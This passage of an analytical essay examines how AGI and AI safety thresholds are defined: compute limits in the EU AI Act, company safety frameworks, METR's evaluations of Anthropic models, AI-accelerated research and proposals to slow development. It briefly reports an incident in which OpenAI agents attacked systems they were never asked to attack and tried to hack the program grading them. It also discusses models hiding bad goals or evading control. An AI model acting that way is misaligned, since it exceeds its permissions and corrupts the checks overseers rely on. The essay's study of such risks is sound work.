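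The companies reportedly agreed to define AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject financial tests like this because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also make billions. Accountants can check profit, which may be why the test appealed to two companies that didn't want to argue about intelligence. But profit doesn't measure risk, and a very dangerous system would not have counted as AGI under this test if its developer never sold it.

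In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI. The panel would still have had to choose a definition, and the same system could count as AGI under one but not another. In April 2026 the companies dropped the term from their agreement, so by September their contract no longer depended on whether Brockman was right. OpenAI's new principles, published by its chief executive, Sam Altman, also focused less on a future AGI than its charter had, and more on the present, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

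### Whether to drop the term

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna would be glad to see people stop using the term AGI. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they treat AGI as part of the hype that companies use to sell AI. They argue that nobody can say clearly what it is, but the promise of it attracts money and distracts people from the harm that existing products do.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that no particular level of ability will bring sudden changes, because institutions adopt new technology slowly. If a company announced that it had built an AGI, nobody would have to do anything differently.

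The reaction to Astra supports their argument about the AGI label. The argument is weaker for particular dangerous skills, which can matter as soon as a model has them. OpenAI changed its plans because of Astra's hacking ability before most customers could use the model.

The disagreement about definitions is also a problem for researchers who make AGI their goal, because two laboratories could both say they were pursuing AGI and have very different plans. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several conflicting definitions. The psychologist Gary Marcus asks for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's, while another definition requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

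In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still find the idea useful for planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they recommend treating AGI the same way. A government might want to prepare for mass unemployment, new weapons and very fast scientific progress, and "AGI" is a convenient name for the situation in which they could arrive together.

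Their evidence also shows how easily the term can mislead planners. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap is reasonable, because employers may be slow to adopt machines that could do the work. But the report finds that rewording a single definition can also move the date by 10 to 15 years. In 2024 war games, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

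Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should be clear about which definition they are using. Morris and colleagues would do this by attaching a level to the term, so that people who disagree about "AGI" might still agree that a system is Competent but not yet Expert. This would help with questions about jobs, which depend heavily on how many kinds of work a system can do and how well.

A definition of AGI would help less with safety. The RAND report warns that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition, and the events it suggests as reasons to revise a plan don't depend on the term. They include AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research. A government would need yet another trigger for biological weapons. If it waited for AGI before restricting anything, an AI that could design such weapons would remain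 on sale.

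## Where safety thresholds are set

Laws and company policies usually require stricter safeguards for an AI system based on how much computation its training took, how general it is, which dangerous things it can do, or how much harm it could cause. Many combine several of these criteria, and few use AGI as the threshold.

### Computation and generality

Under the EU AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can work out the number before training begins, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. With N parameters and D tokens,

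operations ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the limit.

No other measure can be applied as early and as definitely as computation, but computation is a crude guide to danger, so the EU only presumes that a model above its limit poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that such a model is harmless, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the limit poses systemic risk.

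Either way, the model has to be general-purpose, which the Act defines as showing significant generality and performing a wide range of distinct tasks competently. As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Looking for breadth makes sense if the worry is loss of control, but breadth is a poor guide to the risk of misuse.

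### A biological model that neither rule covers

Evo 2 is the DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data. They trained its largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. By the formula above, that took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU's limit. A successor trained with ten times the computation would exceed the limit but probably still wouldn't count as general-purpose, because it would produce DNA rather than language, images or video.

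Someone could dispute this, since Bengio and colleagues count even AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. The Act also lists biological sequences among the factors the Commission can consider in deciding whether a model below the limit poses systemic risk, but the Commission can use that power only on general-purpose models.

A lower limit for biology would cover some models that fall below the general one. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but set the limit at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its lower limit would have covered Evo 2, which took 22 times that many operations to train, but not MegaSyn, the program that proposed VX on an old Mac. A government worried about narrow tools therefore has to assess what they can do.

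### Dangerous capabilities

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them. The frameworks are based on an if-then rule. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards, and if it can't provide them, it should pause.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI then needs safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could open up new routes, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI assigned this level to GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking,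 manipulation and AI research, and also covers models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. Anthropic changed both thresholds between its two 2026 risk reports.

A threshold of this kind would catch a dangerous biological model if the model's developer had one, but university laboratories and small companies usually don't. The large companies' frameworks also have gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody had listed yet. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe"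 with no stated way to measure them.

The scores measure documents rather than behaviour, and a young industry was bound to do badly against standards from nuclear power. But a company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored 54%, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using known methods.

### Size of harm

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

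The law's threshold of fifty casualties is far below the 800 million people in Grey and Segerie's definition of a catastrophe. The law can set a low threshold because it imposes much less than a ban. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. "Large" means more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue for the year.

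The number of casualties comes closest to what people fear, but nobody can measure it before the harm happens. Until then, a developer still has to forecast it from the model's capabilities and who will use it. SB 53 covers only models designed for general use whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how many casualties are forecast. A narrow model that could start a pandemic and kill millions would therefore be outside this law too.

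Federal law might also override California's. Amodei argues that any federal AI bill should set a minimum that states can add to, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that states must stay free to respond as they see fit.

### Why the inability argument expires

Developers can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a particular harm, because safeguards would stop it even if it had the skill, or because it is unlikely to try. The first argument is the simplest because an ordinary test can support it. Testers choose a task that is easier than causing the harm and that anyone causing it would have to be able to do. If the model fails at this task even with good tools and many attempts, it can't cause the harm either.

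If the model passes a capability test, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is too limited to cause catastrophe, even though the model may not be dangerous. The developer then needs a harder test or a different kind of argument. As models improve, harder tests become slow and expensive to build, and eventually there may be no task that is both safe to try and hard enough that the model fails it.

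In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage, partly because the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Part of the reasoning was that earlier models couldn't have hidden bad goals through months of heavy use without showing some sign of them, and that Mythos Preview came from a similar process. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was unusually large. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring and security that it considered tolerable for a model this capable but not for much more capable ones.

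In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but it would have needed more hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. In September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests on Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. That information may have been better evidence than a few more tests, but it came from the company whose model METR was assessing.

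By then Anthropic's own rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher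 risk if there were one. The review was light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

If the risk of catastrophe is low mostly because a model lacks skill, it can rise quickly even if nothing else gets worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt a catastrophic act, a 1% chance that it has the skill to succeed, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The combined risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. If a new model has a 50% chance of having the skill and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk is one in 40.

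A developer in that position has to rely on the other two arguments, and neither is strong yet. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research that is still open. Safeguards against misuse are further along, but they can fail unnoticed. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons had contained a gap for eleven months.

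### How far below the danger a threshold has to be

A developer who tests a model today won't know what its successor can do until the next test. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that abilities just below it can't grow to a dangerous level before that test.

METR's time horizon gives a rate of growth to work with. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If ability doubles every T months and tests are t months apart, it grows between tests by a factor of

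m = 2^(t/T).

With tests every six months, m is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. The threshold can be no higher than D/m, where D is the level at which danger begins.

Suppose danger begins when a model can complete tasks that would take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. This figure is invented, and a long horizon isn't dangerous in itself. The table shows how high the threshold could be. It also shows growth at the rate METR estimated earlier, with the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

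| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months | Highest threshold at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 132 hours |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 90 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 50 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 16 hours |

At the faster rate, testing every six months requires about the same margin as testing once a year did at the slower rate. With yearly tests, the threshold would have to be 16 hours, which the best public models have already passed. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude, though without a calculation, that annual assessments will be too slow to guide decisions if AI advances quickly in the late 2020s.

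In practice, the margin has to be larger. If a company needs three months to build safeguards after a test, ability grows for nine months instead of six, by a factor of 5.7, and the threshold falls to 28 hours. The measurements are also imprecise. METR (2026) improved its set of tasks in January, but the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's ability was still 2.3 times the best estimate. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Allowing for a 2.3-fold error would lower the six-month threshold from 50 hours to 22.

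Progress also jumps with each new model. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a model that far ahead would be almost four times as capable as expected, which is more than the six-month margin allows for.

A margin rules out some systems that would have been safe. In the notation of the safe window, the condition h(x) < H becomes h(x) < H/m. Suppose a customer needs a model that can do 80-hour tasks. Without a margin, any model between 80 and 160 hours would be useful enough and safe. With tests every six months, the limit falls to 50 hours, so no model that meets the customer's need is allowed. With tests every three months, the limit is 90 hours, so models between 80 and 90 hours are allowed. More frequent testing can therefore make room for useful systems without making any system safer, as long as the tests can still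 measure the best models.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Faster progress makes every margin too small, so a company might treat the pace itself as a warning. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, using a doubling of the earlier pace as its benchmark. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

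METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

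METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. The evaluators agreed that Anthropic's July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

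Using a forecast makes sense for an early warning, because a company that waits for certainty uses up its margin while it waits. But a forecast also gives the company considerable freedom over when to announce the result. Measurement could not have settled the matter, because a method with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. A threshold this hard to measure needs a rule for doubtful cases. For example, the company could treat the threshold as crossed once the upper end of the range reaches 2, as it did in METR's figures.

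Outsiders can't check the judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a legitimate safety concern and also a commercial one.

### A threshold costs most when it matters

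A promise to stop at a certain level of ability costs a company nothing while its models are far below that level. Suppose customers would pay $500 million a week for a new model that crosses the threshold, and the required safeguards will take ten weeks to build. Keeping the promise would then cost the company $5 billion in sales, and customers may move to a rival in the meantime. The skill that puts a model over the threshold is often one customers want, such as finding software flaws or doing research.

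The company's own staff usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and when the evidence is unclear, they can decide that it hasn't. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear explanation. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders can't tell whether a revision is an improvement unless the company publishes each change and the reason for it.

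Anthropic's August report is a small example. The public and private wordings were both defensible, but the public one was more favorable to the company. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Companies sometimes accept the downsides, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did when it paused general releases, but they could have decided otherwise.

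### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. At METR's rate of doubling, ability grows by a factor of 3 to 10 in that time.

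Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help where the law requires it. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, which at least gives the company less control over whether outsiders hear about a threshold. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong.

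In the follow-up essay of 30 November, he proposed laws to go with the plan. One would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Another would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

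Anthropic also took two steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such work. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

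Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect the delay to change little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model of AI progress, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Much of the progress happens anyway because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

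Waiting periods cause longer delays if they apply to every new AI model. In the same forecast, a 14-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by about two months. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delays. Both estimates depend on one group's assumptions about how AI research speeds up, so they don't confirm each other.

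Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures comes close to that. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of its computing power that a company can use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of progress by a year. Independent auditors would check how each company used its computers. The cap avoids the hardest problem with capability thresholds, which is deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, but it slows harmless research as much as dangerous research.

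The forecasts estimate how long the pause delays dangerous capabilities, not how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its models against theft, the benefit could be much larger than three days suggests. It is harder to judge from outside whether the pause is real. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another saw the transfer of staff as a real sacrifice. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), so the pause is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a delay that hurt its share price.

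### Could safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

Thresholds and pauses are supposed to buy time for better safeguards. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that better safeguards might do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

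1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safeguards make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't add safeguards. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false.

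An optimist rejects the first premise. Let the first failure kill a people without safeguards and b people with them, and let p be the chance that a failure happens at all once the safeguards are in place. Safeguards then lower the expected number of deaths in the first failure if

pb < a, or p < a/b.

If a is 10,000 and b is 100 million, p must be below one in 10,000. If safeguards prevented 99% of failures, expected deaths would still rise a hundredfold. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can be good enough, because they depend on fallible people and equipment, and because preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. Even if AI increased safety and danger equally, a temporary lapse in safety would do more damage as AI became more powerful.

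However, the inequality includes only the first failure. If developers carry on after a small disaster and have the large one later, a + b people die without safeguards, compared with b with them. Cappelen and colleagues consider this reply and answer that an early disaster might frighten people into preventing the later one. So the argument depends on whether people learn from small failures and whether safeguards would keep them from learning.

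The summer of 2026 provides some evidence that they do learn. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident killed nobody, yet it became one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. But nobody had to remove a safeguard to learn from it. Developers can also find failures deliberately by testing models in isolation, monitoring them and letting outsiders investigate. These safeguards reveal failures while AI is still weak, which is the opposite of what the third premise assumes.

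Another reply is that measures such as shutting down damaged systems or stockpiling medicines could limit the harm from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to such ordinary measures, but think the worst cases would overwhelm them. They concede more about measures that both prevent a failure and reduce its harm, like handles on the rock face that the climber can grab as she falls.

Their strongest argument is that AI attracts more investment if it seems safe, and so becomes powerful sooner. Amodei admits that Anthropic faces a version of this problem. It can best influence other companies' safety practices by leading the field, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because even the best practices in the industry are "woefully inadequate", and because a company in second place can also set an example.

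The argument applies more strongly to some thresholds than to others. A rule that stops development at a fixed level limits the damage a later failure could do, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. Most company frameworks instead let a developer move to a more powerful model once the safeguards for the present one are good enough, and Amodei's proposed law would work the same way. The argument has some force against these conditional rules unless the developer also shows, before each step up, that its safeguards will hold at the next level.
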